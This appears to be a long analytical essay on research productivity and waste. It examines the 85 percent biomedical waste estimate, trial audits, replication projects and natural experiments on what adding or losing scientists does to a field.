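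The discoverers would have been hard to pick in advance. Chai used the publication records of 3,910 scientists to predict who would be an author of the prize-winning paper. Measures such as experience, collaboration and the prestige of their institutions explained 0.6 percent of the variance, and adding earlier publications and citations raised this to 0.8 percent. These figures are low partly because the paper had only six authors. A model that placed all six in the most promising tenth of the list, but could not rank people within that tenth, would explain only 1.4 percent. A funder using such a model would still have to support all 391 people in that tenth to be sure of including the six.

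The researchers who missed the discovery of RNA interference also contributed to it. Chai treats Guo and Kemphues's 1995 worm result as a missed opportunity, while a study tracing RNA interference back to earlier research would count it as a contribution. Both descriptions are accurate, because Guo and Kemphues missed the discovery but published a result that didn't fit the accepted explanation, which other people could then try to explain. If fewer people had experimented on petunias, fungi and worms, there would probably have been fewer such results to connect, though one case can't show how much longer the discovery would have taken.

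Fire and Mello may have been easier to replace than their prize suggests. A plant group, Waterhouse, Graham and Wang, also reported in 1998 that double-stranded RNA silences genes very effectively. One plant scientist told Chai that, after ten years of steady progress, people in that field had expected the result. Without Fire and Mello, plant scientists would still have known that year that double-stranded RNA was the trigger. Animal researchers might have taken longer, since they had paid little attention to the earlier results from plants. How much Fire and Mello added depends largely on how long that delay would have been.

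## The estimate that 85 percent of biomedical research is wasted

Of the 101 promising discoveries followed in the previous section, only one had come into extensive use about twenty years later. Many of the others probably failed because most ideas for treatments turn out to be wrong, and nobody can know which without testing them. But research can also fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. A team may never publish its results, or may run a trial so badly that nobody can trust what it found. *Avoidable research waste* is research made unusable by preventable faults like these.

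*Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* (Chalmers and Glasziou, 2009) estimated that such faults waste more than 85 percent of biomedical research. Iain Chalmers helped to establish the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews (studies that collect and assess all the research on a question). Paul Glasziou is a professor of evidence-based medicine. The estimate soon reached people choosing careers through articles such as 80,000 Hours' *Is most research a waste?* (2013), which quoted the paper at length. Even if 85 percent of research is useless, it doesn't follow that most researchers are useless.

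### How three losses of half produce the figure

The 2009 paper gave the calculation in one sentence. So many people reacted with disbelief that Glasziou and Chalmers spelled it out in *Is 85% of health research really "wasted"?* (2016). Of 100 research projects, 50 are published. Half of those are reported completely and clearly enough for other people to use, which leaves 25. Half of those have no serious, avoidable design flaw, which leaves 12.5. The other 87.5 are wasted, which Chalmers and Glasziou rounded down to 85. At that rate, $170 billion of the roughly $200 billion that the world spends on health research each year would be wasted.

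The 85 percent is an estimate that Chalmers and Glasziou based on multiplying three rates, each roughly half, from separate groups of studies. Nobody took a sample of biomedical projects and checked each one for all three faults.

### The evidence for each half

The 2009 paper's estimate of how much research is published relied on a review of 79 studies that followed up research first presented in conference abstracts. After nine years, 53 percent had been published in full. In 2016, Glasziou and Chalmers instead cited registered clinical trials, about half of which are never published in full. In conference slides, Glasziou cited a 2009 review that found a higher publication rate, 66 percent.

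About 60 percent of trial reports described the treatment well enough for a clinician to use it. Researchers could raise this to 90 percent by checking references, contacting authors and searching further, which means that much of the missing information still exists. Chalmers and Glasziou also estimated that over half of planned trial outcomes go unreported.

The evidence on design included 234 trials in leading general medical journals. The people enrolling patients in a trial should not be able to tell which treatment the next patient will get, because they could then steer healthier patients towards one of the treatments. Safeguards against this were inadequate in 18 percent of the trials and unclear in another 26 percent. Chalmers and Glasziou also counted starting a study without checking earlier research as a design fault. Of 24 trial authors who answered a survey, only 11 had known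 about the relevant systematic reviews when they designed their trials.

Using these percentages instead of rounded halves lowers the estimated waste to between 74 and 82 percent. If 53 percent of projects reach publication, 60 percent of reports are adequate and 56 percent of trials clearly protect against steering, 18 of every 100 projects are not wasted. If the unclear trials were also sound, that number rises to 26. Counting missing outcomes and neglected earlier research would push the estimate of waste back up.

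A bigger weakness is that nearly all of this evidence comes from clinical trials. Chalmers and Glasziou thought it reasonable to assume that other research has the same problems, and in 2016 they wrote that the problems were at least as great in preclinical research (laboratory and animal work that precedes trials in patients). But they reported that over two-thirds of British government and charitable spending on biomedical research went to basic research, and less than 10 percent to evaluating treatments. The 85 percent estimate is therefore an extrapolation from a small part of biomedical research to all of it.

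### Correlated faults and smaller losses

Multiplying the three rates is correct only if each describes the projects that passed the earlier stages. Glasziou and Chalmers point out that the studies of reporting looked only at published work, so multiplying by the reporting rate is sound. They acknowledge that they assume design flaws are equally common in published and unpublished research, and defend this by saying that the correlation between design flaws and publication seems modest.

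Their defence leaves out the overlap between poor reporting and poor design. The 234 trials were all published, so the 50 percent for design is already a rate among published studies. But a team careless enough to run a flawed trial may also write a poor report. If the same 25 of the 50 published studies have both faults, the other 25 have neither, which is twice as many as in the original calculation. If no study has both faults, all 50 have one or the other, and none are left.

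| Loss at each stage | Wasted if the two faults are independent | Wasted if the same published studies have both | Wasted if no published study has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 75% | 100% |
| 30% | 66% | 51% | 72% |

Changing the loss at each stage from 50 to 30 percent changes the estimate more than any plausible correlation does. Most research has some preventable fault in every case in the table, but in the most favourable case the share is only just over half.

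*Profiles of research waste in randomized clinical trials* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives data on how often these faults occur together. Of 186 published breast cancer trials, 37 had inadequate reports and 30 had serious design limitations. If the faults were independent, about 6 trials would have both, and 8 did. On this evidence, assuming independence introduces little error.

### How much repair could recover

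Publishing lost trials and repairing poor reports would recover about 43 percent of the waste by Glasziou and Chalmers's own numbers, though they suggested it might recover up to 75 percent. If all 100 projects were published and well reported, the half with design flaws would still be unusable, as they acknowledge. The number of usable projects would rise from 12.5 to 50, which recovers 37.5 of the 87.5 wasted projects.

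Glasziou and Chalmers don't explain the 75 percent, but it may be the share of all projects that are never published or are poorly reported (50 plus 25 of every 100). Half of those also have design flaws, so publishing them properly would not make them sound. Recovering the research also gets harder with time, because data are lost. They cite an estimate that perhaps 7 percent disappear each year, which would leave less than half after ten years.

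Still, recovering 43 percent of the waste would quadruple the number of usable studies without starting a single new one.

### Audits of whole groups of trials

Several teams have since each checked a single set of trials for all three faults, so they didn't have to multiply rates from different sources. *Characteristics and Research Waste Among Randomized Clinical Trials in Gastric Cancer* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) covers 137 trials. *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 164 trials of treatments that act on the immune system, for allergies as well as cancer. The table compares them with Tang and colleagues' full set of 240 breast cancer trials. The middle two columns are shares of published trials only.

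| Trials | Unpublished | Poorly reported | Flawed design | At least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric cancer (Lu and colleagues) | 41% | 20% | 78% | 87% |
| Immunotherapy (Li and colleagues) | 55% | 16% | 50% | 77% |
| Breast cancer (Tang and colleagues) | 23% | 20% | 16% | 47% |

The total for gastric cancer is almost exactly the 87.5 percent that Chalmers and Glasziou calculated. Other audits found similar totals. Lu and colleagues cite one that found 85 percent for trials in surgery. *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials* found 84 percent for weight-loss surgery, and a later audit with nearly the same title found 87 percent for acid reflux and hiatus hernia.

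But the components of the gastric cancer total differ from Chalmers and Glasziou's. Only a fifth of the published reports were inadequate, compared with the half they assumed, while over three-quarters of the published trials counted as flawed. A report counted as adequate if it contained at least 75 percent of the items on a standard checklist, and more reports would have been inadequate under a stricter threshold.

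The definition of a flawed design matters even more. Lu and Li and their colleagues counted a trial as flawed if its report left the risk of bias unclear, so a team that used a good method but forgot to describe it would fail on design. This may explain why all 12 of the poorly reported immunotherapy trials also counted as flawed. Tang and colleagues counted only trials at high risk of bias, because they thought that less serious concerns mostly reflected missing information. They also didn't penalise trials for failing to cite a systematic review. If the gastric cancer trials had the same 16 percent rate of design flaws as the breast cancer trials, and the faults were independent, their total would have been about 60 percent instead of 87.

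Some of the difference is presumably real. Breast cancer trials were published more often, and about 70 percent of them had industry funding. But the estimate can move by tens of percentage points depending on how auditors treat missing information, so it is not a constant of biomedical research. Rosengaard, Andersen and colleagues (2024) repeat the 85 percent figure in *Several methods for assessing research waste in reviews with a systematic search*, but note that it is uncertain how people assess avoidable waste in particular kinds of study.

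The largest recent audit of trial quality, *Tolerating bad health research* (Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues, 2022), covered only bias. Pirosca and colleagues randomly selected up to two recent systematic reviews from each of Cochrane's clinical groups and collected the reviewers' judgements of every trial in them. Of the 1,640 trials with a judgement, 62 percent were at high risk of bias, 30 percent were unclear and 8 percent were at low risk. Pirosca and colleagues call the high-risk trials "bad" and estimate that these trials cost from £726 million to over £8 billion, depending on the assumed cost per participant.

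A trial was rated at high risk of bias overall if it was at high risk in any one category, such as how it assigned patients or dealt with missing results. Nearly all the reviews used a tool with six categories. If trials had an independent 15 percent chance of failing each one, 62 percent would fail at least one, so the result is compatible with researchers getting each category right most of the time. A single serious bias is often enough to make a result untrustworthy, as Pirosca and colleagues would reply, but a bias can also be too small to change the conclusion.

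Pirosca and colleagues conclude that 88 percent of trial spending is wasted and compare this with the 85 percent from 2009. The 88 percent is the share of participants who were in high-risk or unclear trials, which means counting every unclear trial as worthless. It also leaves out non-publication. If design alone wasted 88 percent, and the other two losses were still half each, only 3 of every 100 projects would survive all three. The two estimates are similar by coincidence and do not confirm each other.

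Pirosca and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Yordanov and colleagues, which estimated that simple changes at the design stage would have made important improvements to 42 percent of trials with a risk of bias. Common problems included leaving patients out of the analysis and handling missing data poorly, both of which a statistician could have fixed cheaply. Blinding patients to a treatment such as physiotherapy is harder. If the 42 percent applied to the high-risk trials that Pirosca and colleagues found, simple changes would have improved about a quarter of all trials.

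### Replications of laboratory research

The audits cover clinical trials, but most biomedical research happens in laboratories. The best evidence on laboratory work comes from attempts to repeat published experiments. Such attempts measure something different from the 85 percent figure, because an experiment can be well designed, well reported and published and still give a result that nobody can reproduce.

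Concern about this goes back to *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which used a mathematical model rather than replications. For example, suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true, and 5 percent of the false ones pass the test by chance. Studies large enough to detect 80 percent of the true effects would produce 80 correct findings and 45 false ones. Studies that detect only 20 percent would produce 20 correct findings and 45 false ones, so most findings would be false. In a reply with the same title, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they considered the proof partly circular because the model allowed even good studies to provide only modest evidence.

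A decade later, in *Meta-Research*, Kousta, Ferguson and Ganley (2016) justified the decision of the journal *PLOS Biology* to begin accepting research about research. They cited Ioannidis, the 85 percent figure and a 2015 paper by Freedman and colleagues on the cost of irreproducible preclinical research. Since then, replication projects have provided direct evidence.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. It completed only 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate the size of the original effects were publicly available for just 4 of the 193. This suggests that reporting is at least as bad in laboratories as in trials, even among influential papers. However, the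 team also ran into technical problems during the experiments, so not all 143 missing replications can be blamed on poor reporting.

In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington, Mathur and colleagues report the results of the 50 completed experiments, many of which tested several effects. They counted a replication as a success if it met at least three of five criteria. By this standard, 40 percent of the positive effects and 80 percent of the null effects replicated, or 46 percent overall. The median positive effect was 85 percent smaller than in the original experiments, which is unrelated to the estimate that 85 percent of research is wasted.

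The success rate depends heavily on the criterion. Only 43 percent of positive effects were again statistically significant in the same direction, compared with the roughly 87 percent expected if the original results had been accurate. But 79 percent were in the same direction, significant or not. If real effects always repeat their direction and nonexistent ones do so half the time, about 58 percent of the effects were real, though many were presumably exaggerated.

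In 2025, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported lower rates for a random sample of Brazilian life science articles, rather than for influential papers. Its coordinators explain in eLife's *Reproducibility* that they chose 60 experiments that used one of three common methods and asked three laboratories to repeat each one. The initiative obtained 97 valid replications of 47 experiments.

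| Criterion | Share of experiments that met it |
|---|---|
| Original effect within the range predicted from the replications | 45% |
| At least half of the replicating laboratories judged it a success | 40% |
| Combined replication result within the original's margin of error | 26% |
| Combined replication result statistically significant | 19% |
| At least half of the individual replications significant | 15% |

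The laboratories worked only from the published articles, because the coordinators wanted to know whether a reader could repeat the work. Some failures may therefore reflect missing details, so the project doesn't show that 55 to 85 percent of Brazilian biomedical research is false. Results also varied a great deal between laboratories repeating the same experiment, even though they didn't know the original result and had no reason to favour any outcome. The coordinators take this as a sign that the methods are technically difficult. They had trouble with this in their own project, where they had to discard almost a third of the replications for reasons such as departures from the protocol.

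Research can be useful even if its replication rate is low. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that picks out ideas worth testing in patients. Suppose that 5 percent of all candidate treatments work in the laboratory, and that 40 percent of those with a promising published result do. A treatment chosen from the published results is then eight times as likely to work as one chosen at random from all candidates, even though most of the published results are wrong. The quality of this selection also depends on how many good ideas preclinical research rejects, which replicating published successes cannot measure.

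### Why faulty research can still have value

Chalmers and Glasziou's calculation is too simple because it gives a project full value if it passes all three stages and no value otherwise. Their later paper, *Ill informed replications will increase our avoidable waste of research*, describes eight early trials of steroids for women in premature labour. The first found that the drugs clearly reduced deaths among newborns, but only two of the next seven found a statistically significant reduction. Although most of the trials were too small to settle the matter alone, their pooled results strengthened the case for a treatment that saves babies' lives.

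Pooling trials helps because their chance errors partly cancel out. Suppose a treatment's true effect is 1.4 times the typical chance error of a small trial. One such trial has a 29 percent chance of finding a significant benefit, while four combined have half the error and an 80 percent chance. Someone who judged each trial separately would probably call most of them failures, though together they usually give the right answer. Pooling doesn't correct a bias that the trials share. If all four exaggerate the benefit in the same way, combining them only makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

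In the gastric cancer audit, treatment guidelines cited 35 of the published trials, but only 18 trials in the whole audit were free of faults. Guidelines therefore cited at least 17 trials that Lu and colleagues classed as wasteful. A citation doesn't prove that a trial improved anyone's treatment, but research that guideline writers found useful is hard to call worthless.

An unpublished study can also be useful to the people who ran it, for example by persuading them to abandon a drug. Similarly, Barnett (2025) argues in *90% of scientific research is crap* that a study that fails to answer its question can teach the researchers how to do the next one better. If each faulty project were worth a fifth as much as a sound one, 100 projects would produce the value of 30 sound ones. The loss would be 70 percent rather than 87.5 percent, and faulty projects would account for more than half of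 the remaining value.

Some faulty research does more harm than good, however. Errington, Mathur and colleagues describe an institute that retested over 100 potential drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Earlier studies had reported that the drugs worked in a certain type of mouse, but none worked when the institute tested them in the same type. Eight had already failed in clinical trials that cost millions and involved thousands of patients. If nobody had published the original mouse studies, those patients might have been able to join a more promising trial.

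The calculation also counts every project equally, though a few projects probably account for much of a field's value, as the distribution of citations suggests. Barnett argues that vaccines and life-saving technologies make up for all the mediocre work. The share of value lost depends on whether the most valuable projects are among those that fail, which can't be determined by counting projects. The 85 percent figure may be too high even as a share of spending. In the gastric cancer audit, 61 percent of unpublished trials had fewer than 200 participants, compared with 28 percent of published ones, and small trials usually cost less.

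### Badly chosen questions

The estimate leaves out waste from poorly chosen research questions, which makes it too low. The 2009 paper described this as the first of four stages of waste, but the calculation covers only the last three. A flawless, fully published trial therefore counts as a success even if nobody needed the answer. Glasziou and Chalmers acknowledged the omission in 2016 and said that waste at this stage is harder to estimate.

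Chalmers and Glasziou found mismatches between what researchers studied and what mattered to patients. Only 9 percent of patients with osteoarthritis of the knee wanted more research on drugs, but over 80 percent of trials for the condition tested drugs. Patients and the clinicians treating them were more interested in physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping. Researchers on rheumatoid arthritis had assumed that pain was patients' main concern, but for most patients it was fatigue.

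Researchers can also keep asking a question after others have answered it. *Assessment of research waste part 1* examined 41 publications from trials of calcium and vitamin D, all published at least five years after the evidence had reached a turning point. It classed 30, or 73 percent, as waste because they repeated earlier work or added no new clinical knowledge. Most measured bone density rather than whether patients had fewer fractures.

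But judging whether a question was worth studying is more subjective than checking whether a report exists. The later steroid trials addressed a question the first trial seemed to have answered, and doctors had good reason to want confirmation. Glasziou and Chalmers accept that it takes judgement to decide when necessary replication becomes wasteful duplication.

### Faulty studies and unproductive researchers

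The 85 percent is a share of projects, so it doesn't show how the faults are distributed among researchers. The figure would be the same if one researcher in eight ran only sound projects and the rest ran only flawed ones, or if every researcher completed one sound project in eight. In the second case, a researcher who ran 20 projects, each with an independent one in eight chance of being sound, would have a 93 percent chance of producing at least one sound study.

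The audits suggest that waste depends partly on researchers' circumstances. After allowing for other differences between trials, Tang and colleagues found that the odds of waste were about nine times higher for trials that stopped early, and about 80 percent lower for large trials than for small ones. Trials that stopped early most often did so because they couldn't recruit enough patients. Lu and colleagues found that trials with external funding did better. We would expect these patterns if many faults came from too little support. They don't rule out differences in ability, though, because better researchers may attract more money and patients.

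The figure therefore describes preventable faults in how people run studies, not a fixed share of people who contribute nothing. Dismissing half of the researchers at random would halve the number of sound projects as well as faulty ones. Reducing each of the three losses from 50 to 30 percent would raise the number of sound projects from 12.5 to 34 per 100. A funder could then get as many sound projects as before by funding 37 projects instead of 100, so better practice would save money even if each project cost two and a half times as much.

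This can be an argument for fewer projects. Pirosca and colleagues want funders to reject any trial whose team lacks a statistician and an expert in trial methods, and they accept that this may mean fewer trials overall. If competition for posts and grants makes people rush, a smaller field might also produce more careful work. But Pirosca and colleagues also want funders to train more statisticians and methodologists, and suggest that funders spend close to 10 percent of their budgets on research into better methods. Chalmers and Glasziou had also called for more methodologists in 2009. By this reasoning, a new statistician who helped ten teams avoid basic mistakes could add far more than a new surgeon who started another trial without a statistician.

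## What happened when scientists were added to or removed from a field

Counts of faulty studies and rankings of papers describe the researchers a field already has, so they can't show what it would gain from one more.

Promising fields attract scientists, so comparing large fields with small ones doesn't help much in measuring what each scientist adds. If a new technique leads to a run of discoveries and scientists rush to use it, the field will have both more scientists and more discoveries, even if the latecomers contribute nothing. Economists therefore look for events, such as a political purge, the fall of a government or a sudden death, that change the number of scientists in a field for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

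They then compare the people affected by the event with similar people who were not. Suppose the affected scientists go from ten papers a year to eight, while the others go from ten to eleven. The event reduced the first group's output by three papers a year, not two, provided both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This method, called *difference in differences*, misses anything that changes both groups' output equally. It can therefore show which individuals lost and by how much, but not whether the field as a whole gained.

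### Physicists hired between 1963 and 1975

In 1972, the Coles suggested that physics could shrink without slowing down. They inferred this from citation patterns rather than from a field that had shrunk. The rise and fall in physics hiring between 1963 and 1975, described earlier, was closer to a test. In *Little science, big science revisited* (1985), Stephen Cole and G. S. Meyer measured the share of each year's new assistant professors whose published work was cited at least once within three years of their appointment.

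The share of new hires who earned citations stayed roughly constant as hiring changed, so Cole withdrew the 1972 suggestion. He and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute rises in proportion to the number who enter. Price had argued that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total, which would make the share fall as hiring grows. In the extreme case, if hiring doubled from 100 people to 200 and none of the extra 100 earned citations, a share of 50 percent would fall to 25 percent.

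A constant share implies that later entrants were about as good as earlier ones, at least by this measure, but not that most of them mattered. According to Nintil, only a quarter of those hired between 1963 and 1965 received five or more citations to their work from any of the four periods that Cole and Meyer examined.

One citation is also a low threshold, so the share of outstanding physicists could have fallen without this measure showing it. As physics grew, more people were writing reference lists, which made a first citation easier to get. Cole and Meyer counted only papers in two long-established journals to keep new journals from inflating their figures, but this doesn't fully remove the problem.

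When hiring fell, departments could be choosier, so the share should have risen if they could recognise ability and the applicants were as good as before. It didn't, so either departments couldn't recognise ability or good candidates were leaving. Nintil reports that Cole and Meyer also discussed a decline in the number of talented young scientists and blamed the tighter job market, the risk the Coles had raised in 1972.

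### Soviet mathematicians and the shortage of posts

Cole and Meyer measured only what newcomers achieved. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, also measured what happened to the people the newcomers competed with. For decades, the Soviet government had restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics.

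After the Soviet Union collapsed, just over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those who moved to the United States had published about 18 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 7 for the average American mathematician.

Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians who had worked on the subjects that Soviet mathematicians favoured with those who had worked on other subjects. They measured the overlap as a correlation, which is 1 if an American's papers were divided among subjects in the same proportions as Soviet papers. Americans with a correlation of 1 would have published 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than those with a correlation of 0. The average American published 6.8 in that time, so Borjas and Doran describe the loss as about a third. But most Americans had correlations far below 1. Among those who supervised PhD students,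 the average was 0.09, which implies a loss of 0.2 papers, or 3 percent.

Young mathematicians lost the most. Americans who first published after 1980 were about 10 percentage points more likely to move to another institution if their department hired an émigré, while older colleagues were no more likely to move. The Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the top 10 percent by citations.

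The émigrés brought valuable knowledge. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and no American he asked could help, but a Soviet visitor had the relevant expertise. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Yet even the most exposed Americans who wrote papers with émigrés did not increase their output of highly cited papers. They avoided the decline that affected similar Americans without émigré coauthors, but they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

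Borjas and Doran attribute the losses largely to a shortage of academic jobs. American mathematics departments that granted PhDs had 6,008 full-time staff with doctorates in 1990 and only 6,147 in 1994, and the number fell at the leading departments. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American mathematics, and all of them refused. An émigré who got a job therefore often took one that an American would otherwise have had.

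To find out whether the total grew, Borjas and Doran predicted how much American mathematicians would have published without the émigrés. The last column of the table is calculated from their standard errors.

| Annual output | Predicted without émigrés | Americans' actual output | Émigrés' output | Change in total | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −236 | −607 to +136 |
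| Papers, 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | +284 | −42 to +610 |
| Citations, 1992–2008 | 38,195 | 36,668 | 2,945 | +1,418 | −3,211 to +6,047 |

Borjas and Doran correctly conclude that there is no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total, but for the longer period there is no good evidence against it either. If the émigrés had displaced nobody, the total would have risen by their whole output of 433 papers a year, which is well within the range. For 1992 to 1999, the equivalent figure of 371 is outside the range, so the émigrés almost certainly displaced some American work in those years. The difference between the two periods isn't evidence of a recovery, because Borjas and Doran used a different prediction method for each.

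The totals also leave out anyone who had not published by 1989. In 1991, 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed, and the work they might have done is missing from both the predicted and the actual totals. The totals also omit the effects of teaching. Students supervised by émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but students of Americans in Soviet-style subjects published fewer. Borjas and Doran estimate that this loss outweighed the gain overall, because few students had an émigré supervisor.

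Competition for journal space probably also contributed. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis for 26 countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled, relative to the size and quality of the existing profession. Losses also tended to be larger where mathematicians published in journals that also published many foreigners. Mathematicians could therefore lose out to Soviet competitors who never moved to their country. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, these two factors explained around 80 percent of the variation in losses, though a close fit is easy to get with so few countries.

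This kind of displacement depends on how many posts and journal pages a field has, and those numbers can change. If the foundations had agreed to pay for new posts, more of the émigrés' work would probably have been a net addition. When the number of posts is fixed, a newcomer adds only the difference between their work and that of the person they displace, plus any help they give to others. The émigrés were exceptionally productive, so an average newcomer in their place would presumably have added less.

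### Lost colleagues and lost collaborators

If the number of posts is what limits a field, a department that loses a scientist should be able to hire another who is nearly as good. After 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two events to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities.

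Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), while losing 10 percent of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced it by 0.05. The effect of losing facilities was temporary, but losing scientists still reduced output in the long run, so the departments evidently did not find equivalent replacements. Losing star scientists did the most damage, so this is weaker evidence that ordinary scientists are hard to replace. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad, so other countries gained some of the research that Germany lost.

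Wars usually do several kinds of damage at once, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of losing researchers. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, reports that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 percent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. But about 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, 22 percent of top universities had suffered physical damage, and collaboration with Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40 percent, so the decline in papers combines all these effects.

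Borjas and Doran cite two earlier studies by Waldinger of departments that lost scientists to dismissal. Doctoral students did worse after losing eminent supervisors, but the colleagues who stayed did not become less productive. This suggests that most of a department's loss was the work the dismissed scientists would have done themselves.

Collaborators seem to depend on one another more than colleagues in the same building do. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists, who had died suddenly while still active in research, with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who were still alive. After a scientist's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. According to MIT's announcement, *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), the decline began only several years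 after the death.

These scientists had an average of 47 coauthors each on medical school faculties. If all 47 were equally productive, a loss of 5 to 8 percent each would equal the total output of 2.4 to 3.8 coauthors. A star's counterfactual contribution can therefore be much larger than the papers with the star's name on them, even though someone else may eventually fill the gap.

Azoulay and colleagues examined several possible reasons for the decline. Close and recent collaborators lost about as much as others, and the small difference could have been due to chance, so unfinished joint projects were probably not the main problem. Coauthors also didn't lose more if the star was well connected at the National Institutes of Health, so the star's influence over funding doesn't seem to explain the decline. Coauthors did lose more if they worked on similar topics or if the star's work was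 heavily cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

This may explain why Waldinger found no loss among colleagues in the same department. Two chemists in one department may work on unrelated problems, while coauthors usually work on related ones even when they are at different universities. If so, adding a good researcher mainly helps people working on the same topic, wherever they are.

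### Newcomers after a star's death

The coauthors' decline doesn't show that the star's field slowed down. As the team suggested in the MIT announcement, when one network of collaborators contracts, another might expand to replace it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, some of whom had been ill for a long time.

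They first identified the papers in each scientist's field without using citations or collaborations, since these might change after the death. They started with papers from the scientist's last five years and used an algorithm to find others with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. They then compared these small fields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

After a star scientist died, their collaborators published fewer papers in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published markedly more. Most of them were newcomers from other fields, not the star's existing rivals. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Someone who studied only the collaborators would have seen the loss but missed the new work.

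Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the new entry was in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. But the stars' surviving collaborators could limit entry, since fewer outsiders arrived where those collaborators had power over funding or publication. There was some evidence of the same pattern where the collaborators formed a close-knit group.

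How much an additional researcher contributes can therefore depend on who else is in the field. An outsider with a new approach may contribute little while an established leader's approach dominates, but much more once that dominance ends, even if the number of researchers stays the same.

Science as a whole may gain less than the field does, because the outsiders would otherwise have worked on something else. If a chemist moves into a field and writes ten papers there instead of nine elsewhere, the field gains ten papers but science gains only one. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to subjects with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or particle physics, where they are very large.

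These deaths also don't show what a field would lose if it had fewer ordinary scientists, because a star's death removes a dominant influence as well as a researcher. The death of a little-known scientist probably wouldn't encourage outsiders to enter the field.

### Researchers just above and below the funding line

Most fields grow or shrink more gradually, as funders decide whom to support. In 2011 the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. The agency mostly funds applications in order of their review scores, best first, until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be about equally good, so any later difference between them should come mostly from the grant.

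A grant was worth about $1.7 million but led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Jacob and Lefgren argued that the effect was small because researchers who narrowly missed a grant often found money elsewhere and continued their research.

Comparing winners with near-winners measures how much a grant matters to the applicant, which can be much less than the value of the money to the field, so $1.7 million may buy the field more than one paper. Suppose that Anna wins a grant and Ben narrowly misses one, but Ben then gets a foundation grant that would otherwise have gone to Carla. Anna and Ben each publish 14 papers, while Carla publishes 5 fewer than she would have with the foundation grant. Comparing Anna with Ben shows no effect from missing the grant, even though the field has lost 5 papers.

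The reverse happens when a funder adds a grant. If Ben now wins one too, Carla can have the foundation's money, and most of the benefit appears in her record instead of his. The field's gain depends on how productive the last person in this chain is and whether that person would otherwise have left research.

Missing a grant matters more if there are few other sources of money. Nintil describes a 2018 study by Bol and colleagues of the main Dutch funding scheme for young scientists. Over the following eight years, winners received about three times as much research funding as those who missed out, and between 10 and 26 percent of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants were less likely to apply for further funding. Nintil points out that winners already had noticeably stronger records, so the comparison isn't perfect. But if some good researchers stop applying after one rejection, a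 shortage of early-career funding can shrink a field even if the funder never meant it to.

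## How the value of one more researcher changes as a field grows

The previous section's evidence on émigré mathematicians, dismissed German scientists and grant winners shows what those people added to their fields. To estimate what one more researcher would add to a field of a different size, economists need a general rule for how output rises with research labour. They usually assume a power function, and the main alternative is a logarithm. In a field of 1,000 people, an average newcomer could easily add more than half of the mean output per researcher under a power function, but would add a seventh of it under a logarithm.

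### Two formulas for returns

Let L be a field's quality-adjusted labour, which is the number of researchers with each one weighted by ability. The power function is

output = a × L^λ,

where a is a constant. The exponent, lambda, is the *returns parameter*, the percentage rise in output when L rises by 1 percent. (The lambda in the earlier model of citations is a different quantity.)

In a field of N researchers, a newcomer of average ability raises L by a fraction 1/N and output by a fraction λ/N. The mean contribution is output divided by N, so the newcomer adds λ times the mean. A newcomer with q times the average ability adds λ × q times the mean. In the field of ten researchers described at the start, where the mean is 10, if λ is 0.5, an average eleventh researcher adds about 5 and one with half the ability adds about 2.5.

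If lambda is below 1, the mean contribution also falls as the field grows. With a lambda of 0.5, growing from 100 to 1,000 researchers multiplies output by 3.2, so the mean contribution falls by 68 percent. A newcomer still adds half of the mean, so a newcomer's contribution falls by 68 percent too.

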